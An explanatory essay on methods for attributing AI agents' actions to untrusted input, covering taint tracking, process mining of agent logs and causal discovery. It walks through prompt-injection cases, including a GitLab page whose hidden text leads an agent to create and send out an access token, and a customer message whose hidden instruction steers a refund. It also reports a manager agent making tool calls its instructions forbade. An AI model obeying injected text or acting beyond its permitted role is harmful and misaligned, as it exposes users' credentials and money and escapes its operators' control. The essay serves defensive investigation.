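*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) distinguishes ways that untrusted text can affect a sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code. In explicit content flow, some of the text's content appears in the action's arguments, either copied or reworded. In implicit influence on a decision, none of the content appears in the arguments, but the text changes whether the agent acts or which tool it uses. The text can also have a delayed influence through memory, when the agent saves it in one session and retrieves it in another. Its effect on the later action may be explicit or implicit.

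A single attack can involve both explicit and implicit influence. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The page contains hidden instructions to create an access token and send it to an attacker's address. The address reappears in the final request, so matching would link that request to the page. But the agent must first open the settings, find the token page and create the token, and those steps need not repeat any of the attacker's text.

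Cai and colleagues define implicit influence by an intervention in which they replace the untrusted text with neutral content and check whether the action disappears or its arguments change. A log contains only the run with the original text, so an investigator has to either predict what the agent would have done with the neutral content or rerun the agent with it.

### How NeuroTaint looks for hidden influence

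NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' system, predicts the other run. It examines logs after the fact, using lists of tools whose output might be untrusted and tools that could do harm. Its graph has a node for each tool call, and labels on the nodes and edges identify the untrusted text behind them. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them on retrieval, so a link can span sessions.

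Whenever the agent calls a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint applies up to four tests for explicit flow:

1. It looks in the arguments for a unique random marker that it added to the untrusted text when the agent first received it. This only works if NeuroTaint was already running at the time.
2. It looks for a shared sequence of text at least 15% as long as the shorter of the two texts.
3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and accepts a similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. For text retrieved from memory, the threshold is 0.85.
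4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares each one separately, because a one-line instruction barely affects the overall meaning of a long page.

If all of these fail, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test to check for implicit influence. A language model receives the agent's history and a second version with neutral words, such as "No relevant information found", in place of the untrusted text. The model judges whether the agent would still make the same call. If it judges that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit influence.

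The judge's answer is a guess about another model's behavior, which the investigator could check by rerunning the agent. The test can also miss a cause because it removes one source at a time. Suppose the hidden instruction and a badly worded policy page were each enough to make the agent issue the refund. The agent would still issue it if either one were removed, so even a perfect judge would rule out both as causes.

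Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text was supposed to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 score of 0.928. FIDES, a system that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, had an F1 score of 0.522. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of implicit influence, and FIDES found 17. Where the influence crossed sessions or agents, NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 cases, and FIDES found 5.

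NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the untrusted text and the action shared only a topic. This is a serious weakness for a support agent, whose actions nearly always concern the same topic as the customer's message.

The only evidence of a large advantage over FIDES comes from TaintBench, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves. The two systems were almost level on two existing benchmarks, scoring 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of one and both scoring 0.760 on a subset of the other. But those benchmarks label whether an action was unsafe, not where an influence came from, so they can't show which system traces influence better.

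TaintBench's labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened in a particular run. The main results used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because the stronger model sometimes stopped before making the sensitive call, and the benchmark still counted those scenarios as influence that NeuroTaint missed. The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If the researchers applied it to the scenarios without any influence, it would have prevented some false alarms, but a real user couldn't do the same because nobody knows beforehand which runs are safe.

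NeuroTaint also reads the reasoning that the agent wrote between its actions. If an agent writes that a search result requires it to send data to a certain address, the judge has far less to infer. The refund log contains no such reasoning, and the reported scores don't measure how well the system works without it.

The refund run would probably never reach the counterfactual test. Suppose the shop lists customer messages as untrusted and refunds as sensitive. The second test would find 4417 in both the message and the refund call, and report an explicit flow. Since the counterfactual test runs only when the others find nothing, NeuroTaint would not examine the hidden instruction. An honest customer who quoted an order number would set off the same alert.

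## Mining a process model from many runs

Matching values within one log can't show whether the policy page or the hidden instruction affected the refund. An investigator who has hundreds of logs from the same agent can also look for regularities, such as which steps usually come first, which ones the agent sometimes skips, and where its runs split. Business analysts have used this method, called process mining, on the records of hospitals, banks and offices since the early 2000s, and several groups have recently applied it to AI agents.

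### Event logs and directly-follows graphs

Process mining takes an event log as input. *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm* (Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros, 2006) describes this log as a collection of cases. A case is one execution of a process. Each event in a case has a timestamp and refers to an activity, which is a type of step. For the shop's agent, each conversation is a case, "order lookup" is an activity, and the lookup of order 4417 is an event.

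A directly-follows graph has a node for each activity and an arrow from a to b if b came immediately after a in at least one case. The arrows usually carry counts. For a single run in which no activity repeats, the graph is just the chain of execution edges. Weijters and colleagues use five cases, with the sequences ABCD, ABCD, ACBD, ACBD and AED. Unlike a single ABCD log, these show that B and C can come in either order and that E can replace both, so there is a branching point after A.

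Chat replies don't come with activity names the way tool calls do. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mined a graph of an airline's support agent from its conversations alone. A language model gave the same label to replies such as "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" The resulting graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

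Labels can also hide differences. If the label is the tool's name, a refund of 80 and a refund of 800 count as the same activity. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that records with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing.

### The heuristics miner's dependency measure

Real logs contain errors and rare exceptions, so a single observation is weak evidence for an arrow. The heuristics miner, the algorithm that Weijters and colleagues introduced, scores each pair of activities by how consistently one directly follows the other:

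dependency(a, b) = (|a>b| − |b>a|) / (|a>b| + |b>a| + 1)

Here |a>b| is the number of times b came immediately after a. The score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a is the order lookup and b is the policy read:

| Lookup, then policy | Policy, then lookup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30/51 ≈ 0.59 |
| 40 | 0 | 40/41 ≈ 0.98 |
| 5 | 0 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| 50 | 1 | 49/52 ≈ 0.94 |

The 1 in the denominator keeps the score for five consistent observations well below the score for forty. A single reversal among 51 observations barely lowers the score, but it would make the older alpha algorithm treat the two steps as parallel.

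The analyst can set a threshold for drawing an arrow. The miner also gives every activity except the first at least one predecessor by drawing an arrow from the highest-scoring candidate. Some arrows may therefore appear because of this rule, without strong evidence for them.

The formula uses only the sequence of events, although Weijters and colleagues call these arrows causal relations. The shop's standing instructions might tell the agent to look up the order first and read the policy second. The score would then be close to 1, yet the agent might read the policy just the same if someone disabled the lookup. The measure can also miss real dependencies. If a policy read always comes between the lookup and the refund, the refund never directly follows the lookup, and the score for that pair is 0 even though the price of 80 came from the lookup.

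El Yadouni and Li also tried a frequency measure of this kind on the travel dialogues they used to test matching rules. It keeps a pair of consecutive calls if the pair recurs in at least 60% of similar dialogues. It scored 0.712 on F1, which combines precision and recall, barely above the 0.711 scored by linking every call to the next one. Matching arguments scored 0.936, helped by the dialogues' unique tokens.

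A regular order is still useful as a hypothesis. In every session that Lin and colleagues recorded, the airline agent canceled a booking only after the customer had confirmed. The agent may require confirmation, or it may never have met a customer who skipped that step. To test this, their system, AgentEval, returns to that point in the conversation and changes the customer's next message, for example to a yes before the agent has asked. Tests aimed at specific places in the graph covered 39 to 46 distinct checks per agent, 2 to 7 more than tests written from a summary of the graph.

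### Inferring causes from timestamps

In *The WHY in Business Processes*, Fournier, Limonad and colleagues at IBM (2023) try to use the exact times of events to infer causes from their order. Their first example is a bank that accepts a loan, then emails the customer and archives the file. Acceptance triggers both, but archiving takes longer, so the email comes first in the log. Ordinary miners draw acceptance → email → archive, which suggests that a faster email would speed up the archiving.

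The IBM method draws an arrow from A to B only if the time of B depends on the time of A. In terms of interventions, this means that

P(t_B | do(t_A = c₁)) ≠ P(t_B | do(t_A = c₂))

for some pair of times c₁ and c₂. Nobody intervenes on the bank, so the method estimates the arrows from the log with an existing algorithm called LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model). It assumes that t_B = β·t_A + e, where e is noise independent of t_A.

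LiNGAM uses this noise to find the direction of an arrow. In one of the group's simulations, acceptance occurs 2 to 4 seconds after the start, and the email follows 7 to 9 seconds later. The delay before the email has the same range regardless of when acceptance happened, so when the algorithm predicts the email from the acceptance, the leftover noise is independent of the acceptance time. When it predicts the acceptance from the email, the leftover noise depends on the email time. An email at 9 seconds means that acceptance came at exactly 2, and an email at 13 means exactly 4, but an email at 11 is compatible with anything from 2 to 4. LiNGAM therefore draws the arrow from acceptance to email. If all the noise followed a normal distribution, both directions would fit equally well.

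The group simulated 9,999 loans at a time. When the email always came before the archiving, both miners they tested drew the false arrow. The heuristics miner still drew it in one log with three reversals, where the counts give a dependency score of 0.999. It dropped the arrow only when the researchers changed the durations so that the order reversed often, which left the causal structure unchanged. LiNGAM found the right structure each time, but the simulations satisfied all its assumptions.

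Those assumptions are demanding. The relations must be linear, no more than one duration may follow a normal distribution, loops must be unrolled, and the log must contain every common cause. The last condition is doubtful even in the group's own example, a hospital log of 1,050 patients with suspected sepsis. The method found that registration determined the timing of both general triage and sepsis triage, but found no link between the two. The researchers suggest that a shortage of doctors delayed some of the sepsis triage, but the log doesn't record staffing, and a shortage could have delayed other steps too.

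A busy server could slow several of an agent's model calls at once, and the agent's unrecorded reasoning could influence several later steps. LiNGAM in this form does not allow for such hidden causes, though other algorithms do.

Timing can also show only whether delaying one step delays another, which is less than most investigators want to know. An agent that makes one call at a time can't start a call until the previous one has finished, so a slow order lookup delays the refund whatever the lookup returns. An arrow from the lookup to the refund would correctly predict the effect of a slower lookup, but wouldn't show whether a different order record would have prevented the refund. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that steps can depend on each other in other ways, but leave those dependencies out of their model.

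The method needs a time for every activity in every run, so it can't directly combine runs where the agent skipped a step with runs where it didn't. In a second paper, *The WHY in Business Processes*, David, Fournier and colleagues (2025) group runs by the activities they contain, build a graph for each group and merge the graphs. Where the graphs differ, a gateway shows whether a step leads to all of the steps that can follow it (AND), at least one of them (OR) or exactly one (XOR). A user-set threshold prevents a few records in the wrong order from creating a backward arrow.

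David and colleagues warn that splitting the groups too finely can create false dependencies through Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases makes unrelated things look related. Suppose the shop's agent issues a refund if the claim is valid or the message contains a hidden instruction, and these two conditions are unrelated across all conversations. Even sorting runs by whether they contain a refund would then make the two look linked, because every invalid claim in the refund group comes with a hidden instruction.

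### Specified and accidental branching in a calculator agent

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) applied the heuristics miner and the timing method to a small team of agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. A decomposer breaks a formula into steps, a calculator works them out with arithmetic tools, and a manager delegates the work. The manager's instructions forbid it to call tools. The researchers ran the team 290 times on one input, 1 + 2 − 3 ∗ 4/5.

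In most runs the manager did the arithmetic itself. The graphs showed this because the researchers named each activity after both the agent and the tool, so an addition by the manager had a different node from an addition by the calculator. If they had used only tool names, the two nodes would have merged. The heuristics miner's graph also showed that the calculator sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. The logs showed that the model had put parentheses around parts of the formula before calling the tool.

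The researchers distinguish a decision point, where the developer's instructions provide for a branch, from a variation point, where the branch comes from the model's unpredictability. To classify a branch, they describe it to a language model and ask it to find a matching instruction. In one example, the calculator did the division, and then either the calculator or the manager did the addition. The language model cited the instruction to multiply, divide, add and subtract in that order as implying the branch. That instruction explains why addition followed division, but, as the researchers point out, it doesn't cover the change of agent. A reviewer who accepted the language model's answer would have misclassified a variation point as a decision point.

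They then edited the instructions. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools didn't stop all its calls. The calls stopped after they also rewrote the task and the manager's role to say that only the calculator may use tools. This is better causal evidence than either graph, because the researchers changed the instructions and observed what followed. But they made the last two changes together, so it isn't clear which of them worked.

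### How many runs a branch needs

A branch that appears in 12 of 20 runs might really occur 40% or 80% of the time. Fournier and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of runs needed to estimate a branch's frequency p within a margin E:

n = Z²p(1 − p)/E²

If an agent takes a branch in half of its runs, an investigator needs 385 runs to estimate that frequency within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence (Z = 1.96), since n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.2. More common or rarer branches need fewer runs for the same margin, because p(1 − p), where p is the branch's probability, is largest at 50%.

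Rare branches need a separate rule, since we cannot estimate the frequency of a branch that never appeared. A branch of frequency p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n runs. For a 1% branch, this chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, where 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

Only runs that reach a branching point help estimate how often each branch is taken. In the calculator study, 122 of the 290 runs passed through the branch between the two agents. The reported margin of 5.66 points implies that about 14 of them took the less common path. With 122 runs, the chance of missing a branch taken 1% of the time is 29%. The researchers calculated that reducing that chance to 5% would take 418 more runs of the whole system, and decided against them for a toy example. For the shop, if only one conversation in ten reaches a refund decision, observing that decision 385 times takes about 3,850 conversations.

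Both rules assume the runs are independent draws from one unchanged system. If the developer edited the prompt halfway through, the 385 runs would yield a mixture of two frequencies, and the calculated margin wouldn't apply to either version.

### Repeated runs and pooled runs

When an investigator repeats one input with the same prompt and model, any difference between runs must come from random sampling or from something outside the agent. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, removed most outside variation by using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 tasks ten times. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for the order of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. A step with different tools counts as a complete mismatch in the second score, so that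 score partly reflects tool choice. A graph of tool names alone would still have made these agents look more consistent than they were.

Whether that matters depends on the task. The half of Yagubyan's model-and-task combinations with the more consistent tool order produced correct results 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the other half. Consistency in the arguments didn't predict success, probably because many differences were harmless rewordings of a search, unlike a different amount in a refund call.

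Repeating one input can't reveal the effect of anything that stays the same in every run. If every message contains the hidden instruction, the logs include no refund decision made without it. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, where they used mined runs to repair prompts. Their system finds features of the agent's text that separate successful from failed runs, then has a language model write corrections. It raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of research tasks, by 5.2 percentage points. But comparing successful and failed runs misses any defect present in all of them, so the researchers added a separate check for those defects.

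Pooling runs with different prompts, models or tasks supplies the missing variation but hides where it came from. Suppose one version of the shop's prompt makes the agent look up the order before reading the policy, and another reverses the steps. With 40 runs of each, the dependency score is 0.98 for looking up the order first under the first prompt and 0.98 for reading the policy first under the second. For all 80 runs together it is (40 − 40)/81 = 0, so the graph would suggest that the agent follows no fixed sequence, although it follows one under each prompt.

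Averages across models can mislead in the same way. According to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), repeated runs diverged by the second step in 18.8% of tasks across four models, but the rate was 50.5% for Llama and between 4% and 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

Pooling can also create a false dependency between policy reads and refunds, because a change of prompt can affect both, just as angry messages could. An investigator can correct for this by comparing runs within each prompt version, if the log records the version.

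A branch in the pooled graph shows which paths the agent took, but not whether it needed both. El Yadouni and Li studied three runs in which an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo. The agent found the recipient in the app's friend list in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third, and the researchers at first concluded that both paths were necessary. When they executed each path on all three requests, the phone contacts alone were enough.

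In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) studied 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop at the software company SAP, in which four agents handled orders, stock, preparation and customer service. For similar orders, the preparation agent estimated the waiting time in 13 runs and skipped the estimate in 4. The organizers had induced some of the failures, so such counts don't indicate how often agents skip steps in normal use. Vu and colleagues note that when a log lacks the model's reasoning, an analyst can tell that an agent deviated but not why.

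A more careful method is to compare what different runs did from the same situation. *GraphACM* (2026) merges equivalent states across repeated runs, rather than all calls with the same name, and then compares the next actions. This separates a refund request made before the agent read the policy from one made afterward. But its records omit the reasoning between actions, so two runs at the same node may have had different reasoning in their contexts when the model chose its next action.

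## Unrecorded reasoning as a hidden common cause

Two runs with identical logs up to a certain step can differ in reasoning that the agent wrote but nobody logged. If that reasoning influences two later steps, they will tend to occur together, and an investigator who sees only the steps could mistake one for the cause of the other.

### How an unlogged plan makes two actions correlate

Suppose the shop runs its agent 1,000 times on the same customer message. In half of the runs, random sampling leads the agent to start by writing a plan to find grounds for a refund. With the plan, the agent reads the policy page with probability 0.9 and issues a refund with probability 0.9. Without it, both probabilities are 0.1. Reading the page has no effect on the refund. The expected counts are:

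| What the agent did | Runs with the plan | Runs without it | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy and issued a refund | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Only read the policy | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Only issued a refund | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Neither | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The log shows only the last column. The agent issued a refund in 410 of the 500 runs where it read the policy, so P(refund | read) = 0.82, and in 90 of the 500 runs where it didn't, a rate of 0.18. Despite this difference, blocking the policy page wouldn't reduce refunds. Forcing the agent to read the page doesn't change how common the plan is, so P(refund | do(read)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Forcing it not to read the page gives 0.5 for the same reason.

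More runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the log would contain the same four counts if there were no plan and reading the page itself raised the refund rate from 0.18 to 0.82.

The counts do limit the possible answers. Forcing a read changes nothing in the 500 runs where the agent read the page anyway, and 410 of those ended in a refund. If the agent had been forced to read in the other 500, anywhere from none to all of them might have ended in a refund. P(refund | do(read)) therefore lies between 0.41 and 0.91. By the same argument, the refund rate without reading lies between 0.09 and 0.59. Reading the page could lower the refund rate by up to 18 percentage points or raise it by up to 82.

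### When hidden reasoning confounds

Hidden reasoning is a common cause only if it affects more than one action. Text is the only channel between steps, so either the program must keep the reasoning in the context for later steps, or one stretch of reasoning must lead to several calls. The formal agent model of Qi and colleagues allows for this, because its planning module produces a plan that can cover several steps and the agent picks its next action from that plan.

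AI companies' documentation shows how often these conditions hold. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI tells developers to send reasoning items back along with each tool result, as Codex does. The refund run is a single turn, from the customer's message to the reply, so reasoning from before the order lookup would still be available when the model wrote the refund request. If the customer then sent another message, models released before GPT-5.6 would drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, and GPT-5.6 models would keep it.

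One stretch of reasoning can also lead to several calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example where Claude thinks once, calls a calculator, and then queries a database without thinking again. With interleaved thinking, Claude can think again after each result. Google's Gemini models attach an encrypted record of their reasoning, called a thought signature, to tool calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, when a model requests several calls at once, only the first carries a signature. An investigator who sees two calls in one response with a single signature therefore has reason to suspect that they share a hidden cause.

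A log can sometimes show that hidden reasoning reached a later step, even when nobody can read that reasoning. OpenAI's responses indicate whether the model could use reasoning from earlier turns, and can list reasoning items that the server removed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar list. It also advises developers who delete injected text from a conversation to delete every later thinking block, because the injected text could still influence the agent through that reasoning.

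If the program discards the reasoning after one action, the reasoning acts as noise on that action alone. It helps explain why the agent read the policy in one run and not in another, but it can affect the refund only through the policy read. The model might write a similar plan again before the refund, but it would base that plan on the context at that point, so the old and new plans are independent among runs with the same context.

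Hidden reasoning also can't confound the effect of anything that came before it. In the refund run, the customer's message precedes the reasoning, so the reasoning is a mediator between the message and the refund. Its absence from the log makes it harder to explain how the message led to the refund, but doesn't bias an estimate of whether it did. Confounding is a problem for pairs of later events, such as the refund and the confirmation.

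### Other unrecorded common causes

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists other common causes of events in agents' logs. Some are observable, such as task difficulty and the agent's settings, while others are hidden, such as fluctuations in an outside service's performance. A difficult task can lead to both more tool calls and more mistakes, which makes the extra calls look harmful. A slow order database can make the lookup fail and a later stock check time out.

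The system prompt, the agent's memory and the model version can have similar effects.

Repeating one message with the same prompt, memory and model rules out most of these causes, because they no longer vary between runs. The agent's plan remains a possible cause, since sampling produces different reasoning from identical inputs.

### What FCI returns when causal sufficiency fails

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a causal graph from the correlations in a dataset. Many of them assume causal sufficiency, meaning that no unrecorded variable influences two or more recorded ones. The best known is the PC algorithm. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* explains that PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if the two variables are independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed. It then works out the direction of as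 many remaining edges as it can. In the shop's log, policy reads and refunds are strongly correlated, so the edge stays. Since the read comes first, the analyst would wrongly conclude that reading the policy causes refunds.

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. Hidden variables can leave false edges that PC's tests don't remove, so FCI also has to test sets of variables that aren't neighbors of the pair in question, as *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* describes. The output has several kinds of edge, which the astronomy paper *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects* sets out:

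| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A is a cause of B, perhaps an indirect one |
| A ↔ B | A and B have a hidden common cause, and neither causes the other |
| A o→ B | B doesn't cause A, but either of the first two edges is possible |
| A o–o B | The data don't settle the direction or rule out a hidden common cause |

Given only the policy read and the refund, FCI would return read o–o refund. *AnchorFCI*, a variant for medical data, adds prior knowledge of which variables cannot cause which others. In a log, time order provides such knowledge, since a refund can't cause an earlier policy read. Adding it changes the result to read o→ refund, which still leaves open whether the read caused the refund or unrecorded reasoning caused both.

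A third variable can sometimes show which causal structure is correct. Suppose that in a random half of the runs, the program inserts a reminder about the policy page after the point where the agent would write a plan, and deletes it once the agent has read the page or moved on. When the agent has written a plan, it reads the page in every run with a reminder and in 80% of runs without one. When it hasn't written a plan, it reads the page in 20% of runs with a reminder and in none without one. The overall rates are the same as before, 90% with a plan and 10% without.

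If the plan drives the refunds, the refund rate is 0.5 with or without the reminder. But among runs where the agent read the page, the rate is 0.77 with the reminder and 0.90 without it, because an agent that read the page without a reminder must have had the plan, while an agent with a reminder might have read it without having the plan. FCI uses this pattern to rule out reading the page as a cause of refunds. Together with time order, this gives read ↔ refund, which correctly indicates a hidden common cause.

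If reading the page were the real cause of refunds, the reminder would raise the overall refund rate from 0.44 to 0.56 but make no difference among runs where the agent read the page. FCI would then return read → refund and could also rule out a hidden common cause.

Now replace the reminder with something the customer wrote, such as a complaint about late delivery, which stays in the context. It can affect the policy read and also affect the refund directly. All three variables are then correlated with one another, whichever of the others the analyst holds fixed, and FCI returns:

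complaint o→ read

complaint o→ refund

read o→ refund

This graph allows two explanations. Reading the page might cause refunds, or the agent's plan might cause both the reading and the refunds. This ambiguity is usual for an agent because almost any earlier text can influence almost any later step. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm uses missing edges to detect hidden causes, but graphs built from agents' logs have few missing edges.

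FCI also assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent only if the structure of the graph implies it. This assumption fails if, for example, reading the page makes refunds more likely in one way and less likely in another, and the two effects exactly cancel.

### Versions for time series

Several versions of FCI use the order of events in time. According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), one of them, tsFCI, assumes causal stationarity, meaning that causal relationships stay the same throughout the series. SVAR-FCI uses the same assumption to remove more edges, but it doesn't always reach firmer conclusions. *Characterization of causal ancestral graphs for time series with latent confounders* (2021) gives an example in which a version of tsFCI establishes that one variable affects another, while SVAR-FCI leaves this undetermined.

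Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, found that these methods miss many real links when each variable depends strongly on its own past. Their algorithm, LPCMCI, identifies some direct causes early and holds them fixed in later tests, which makes the remaining links easier to detect. In simulations with this strong dependence, it did much better than SVAR-FCI, especially on links within the same time step.

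Gerhardus and Runge also tried LPCMCI on daily flow measurements from three rivers. The Iller joins the Danube upstream of the Danube gauge, so its flow should affect the Danube reading. The Isar joins further downstream, so only the weather should connect it to the other two. LPCMCI drew an arrow from the Iller to the Danube with most settings, and it always found a hidden common cause of the Iller and the Isar. Some settings also produced a false arrow from the Isar to the Danube. SVAR-FCI found links between the Danube and the Iller and between the Iller and the Isar, but it couldn't determine their type at any of the usual significance levels.

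Agents' logs are a poor match for these methods. A policy read at step 3 may not have the same effect as one read at step 40, so causal stationarity is doubtful. Most logged events are discrete, such as which tool the agent called. On discrete data, LPCMCI's basic version did about as well as the older methods, and its additional rounds made the results worse. The methods also use a limited window of past steps, and a cause from before the window acts as a hidden common cause of the events inside it. A customer's message can affect every later step while it remains in the context, so the window would have to cover the entire run.

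More data would not remove all the ambiguity. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) notes that LPCMCI often can't single out the true graph even with an unlimited sample.

### Logging and randomizing

*Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects* (2025) states that, in general, causal effects cannot be identified in the presence of hidden common causes without further assumptions. An investigator who controls the recording or the inputs can often supply what is needed to identify them.

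The most direct remedy is to log the full context, including the reasoning. The shop could then compare runs that had the same plan. The refund rate is 0.9 among runs with the plan and 0.1 among the others, whether or not the agent read the policy. Averaging over the two groups gives the correct answer of 0.5. Real reasoning is harder to use because no two texts are quite the same. Someone has to sort them into groups, and any important difference within a group remains a hidden common cause.

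Another remedy uses the model's sampling probabilities, and it works even if nobody can read the reasoning. Given the context, the model samples its action with known probabilities, independently of everything else. If the program logs these probabilities, each choice serves as a small randomized experiment. Statisticians call the probability of taking an action in given circumstances its propensity. To estimate the effect of reading the policy, an analyst takes the runs in which the agent read it and weights each one by 1/p, where p is the propensity of reading it in that run.

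In the shop's runs, the 405 refunds that followed both a plan and a policy read have a propensity of 0.9, so they count as 405/0.9 = 450. The 5 refunds that followed a policy read without a plan have a propensity of 0.1, so they count as 5/0.1 = 50. The total is 500 out of 1,000, so the estimate is again 0.5.

The log must contain the probability of the action given the reasoning that the model wrote in that run. If the analyst uses the average rate of 0.5 instead, the 410 refunds count as 820, and the misleading figure of 0.82 returns. The method also needs some uncertainty in each choice. If the plan ends with "I will now open the policy page", the probability of that call may be 0.999, and without a plan it may be 0.001. In 1,000 runs, the analyst would then expect less than one policy read without a plan, and a single such read would count as 1,000 runs. A tool call consists of many tokens,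 and several wordings may amount to the same action, so the analyst has to multiply the token probabilities within each wording and add the products.

Randomizing the inputs avoids the need for these probabilities. In a test environment, the shop could measure the effect of the message by including the hidden instruction in a random half of the messages and comparing the refund rates. To measure the effect of the policy read, it could use the random reminder as an instrument, which is something that changes whether the agent reads the policy but doesn't affect the refund in any other way. The reminder raises the share of runs with a policy read from 0.4 to 0.6. If reading the page were the real cause, the refund rate would rise by 0.128, and the estimated effect would be 0.128/0.2 = 0.64, which is the difference between 0.82 and 0.18. If the plan is the real cause, the refund rate doesn't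 change and the estimate is 0.

The instrument fails if the reminder itself makes the agent more careful about refunds, so the program has to delete the reminder afterward. But on the Claude models described in Anthropic's page on preserved thinking, changing an earlier message invalidates the thinking that came after it, and the next request may fail or go ahead without that reasoning. Investigators can do without an instrument by replaying the run and forcing the action itself.

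### The front-door criterion

If the investigator can neither log nor randomize, a mediator may help. The front-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, applies when X affects Y only through a recorded mediator M, and the hidden common cause of X and Y affects M only through X. The effect is then:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Suppose the policy page does matter, because it contains a clause on exceptions. When the agent opens the page, the clause enters the context in 80% of runs, since the program sometimes cuts the page short. When the agent doesn't open it, the clause still enters the context in 20% of runs, since the program sometimes inserts the clause itself. The chance of a refund is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the agent has the plan and plus 0.2 if the clause is in the context. The agent again has the plan in half of the runs, and the plan has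 the same effect as before on whether the agent opens the page.

In the log, the refund rate is 0.80 when the agent opens the page and 0.20 when it doesn't, a difference of 0.60. The first step of the front-door method is to estimate how opening the page affects the clause. Opening it raises the probability that the clause appears by 0.6. The second step is to estimate how the clause affects refunds, separately for runs where the agent opened the page and runs where it didn't. When the agent opened the page, the refund rate is 0.84 with the clause and 0.64 without it. When it didn't, the rates are 0.36 and 0.16. The clause therefore adds 0.2 in both groups. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is the true effect of opening the page on the refund rate.

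A tool's result is a promising mediator because the tool has no access to the agent's hidden reasoning. The condition that usually fails is that the whole effect must pass through the mediator. The request to open the page normally stays in the context along with the result, and having checked the policy might itself make the model more likely to go ahead. If this added 0.1 to the chance of a refund, the true effect would be 0.22, but the front-door estimate would still be 0.12, and the error couldn't be detected from these records. Written reasoning has the same weakness as a mediator between a message and an action, because the message can still affect the action directly, and measuring that direct effect requires an experiment.

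### Studying only failed runs

Investigators often collect only failed runs, and this selection can create correlations without any hidden common cause (Berkson's paradox). Suppose a tool breaks in 20% of runs and the agent misreads the policy in 20%, and the two problems are unrelated. Either one makes a run fail, and nothing else does. Out of 1,000 runs, 360 fail. The tool broke in 200 of these, and the agent also misread the policy in 40 of those 200, or 20%. In the other 160 failures the tool worked, so the agent must have misread the policy in every one. An investigator who sees only the failures would therefore find misreading far less common when the tool broke.

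If a failure requires both problems at once, every failed run contains both. Neither problem then varies across the failed runs, so a harmless step that occurs in every run looks just as important.

The shop can fix this by keeping some successful runs. If storage is limited, it can save every failure and a random tenth of the successes, then count each saved success ten times to restore the original proportions. LPCMCI can't correct for the problem on its own, because Gerhardus and Runge assume that nothing about a case affected whether it entered the data.

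### Results from systems with known faults

Researchers have tested causal discovery most thoroughly on microservices, which are applications made up of many small programs that call one another. Engineers monitor measurements such as each service's processor use and response time. Researchers overload or slow down one service to create failures with a known cause.

Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine causal discovery methods on artificial data for which they knew the correct graph. With default settings, the F1 scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.54. These are the scores for four of the methods on data that imitates microservices:

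| Method | 10 variables | 10 variables, ignoring direction | 50 variables | 50 variables, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| FCI | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| PCMCI | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The methods were much better at finding which variables are connected than at finding the direction of those connections, and all of them did worse on larger graphs. In an agent's log, time order would settle many of the directions. But a short run has only a few events, not the long series of measurements that a monitoring system records.

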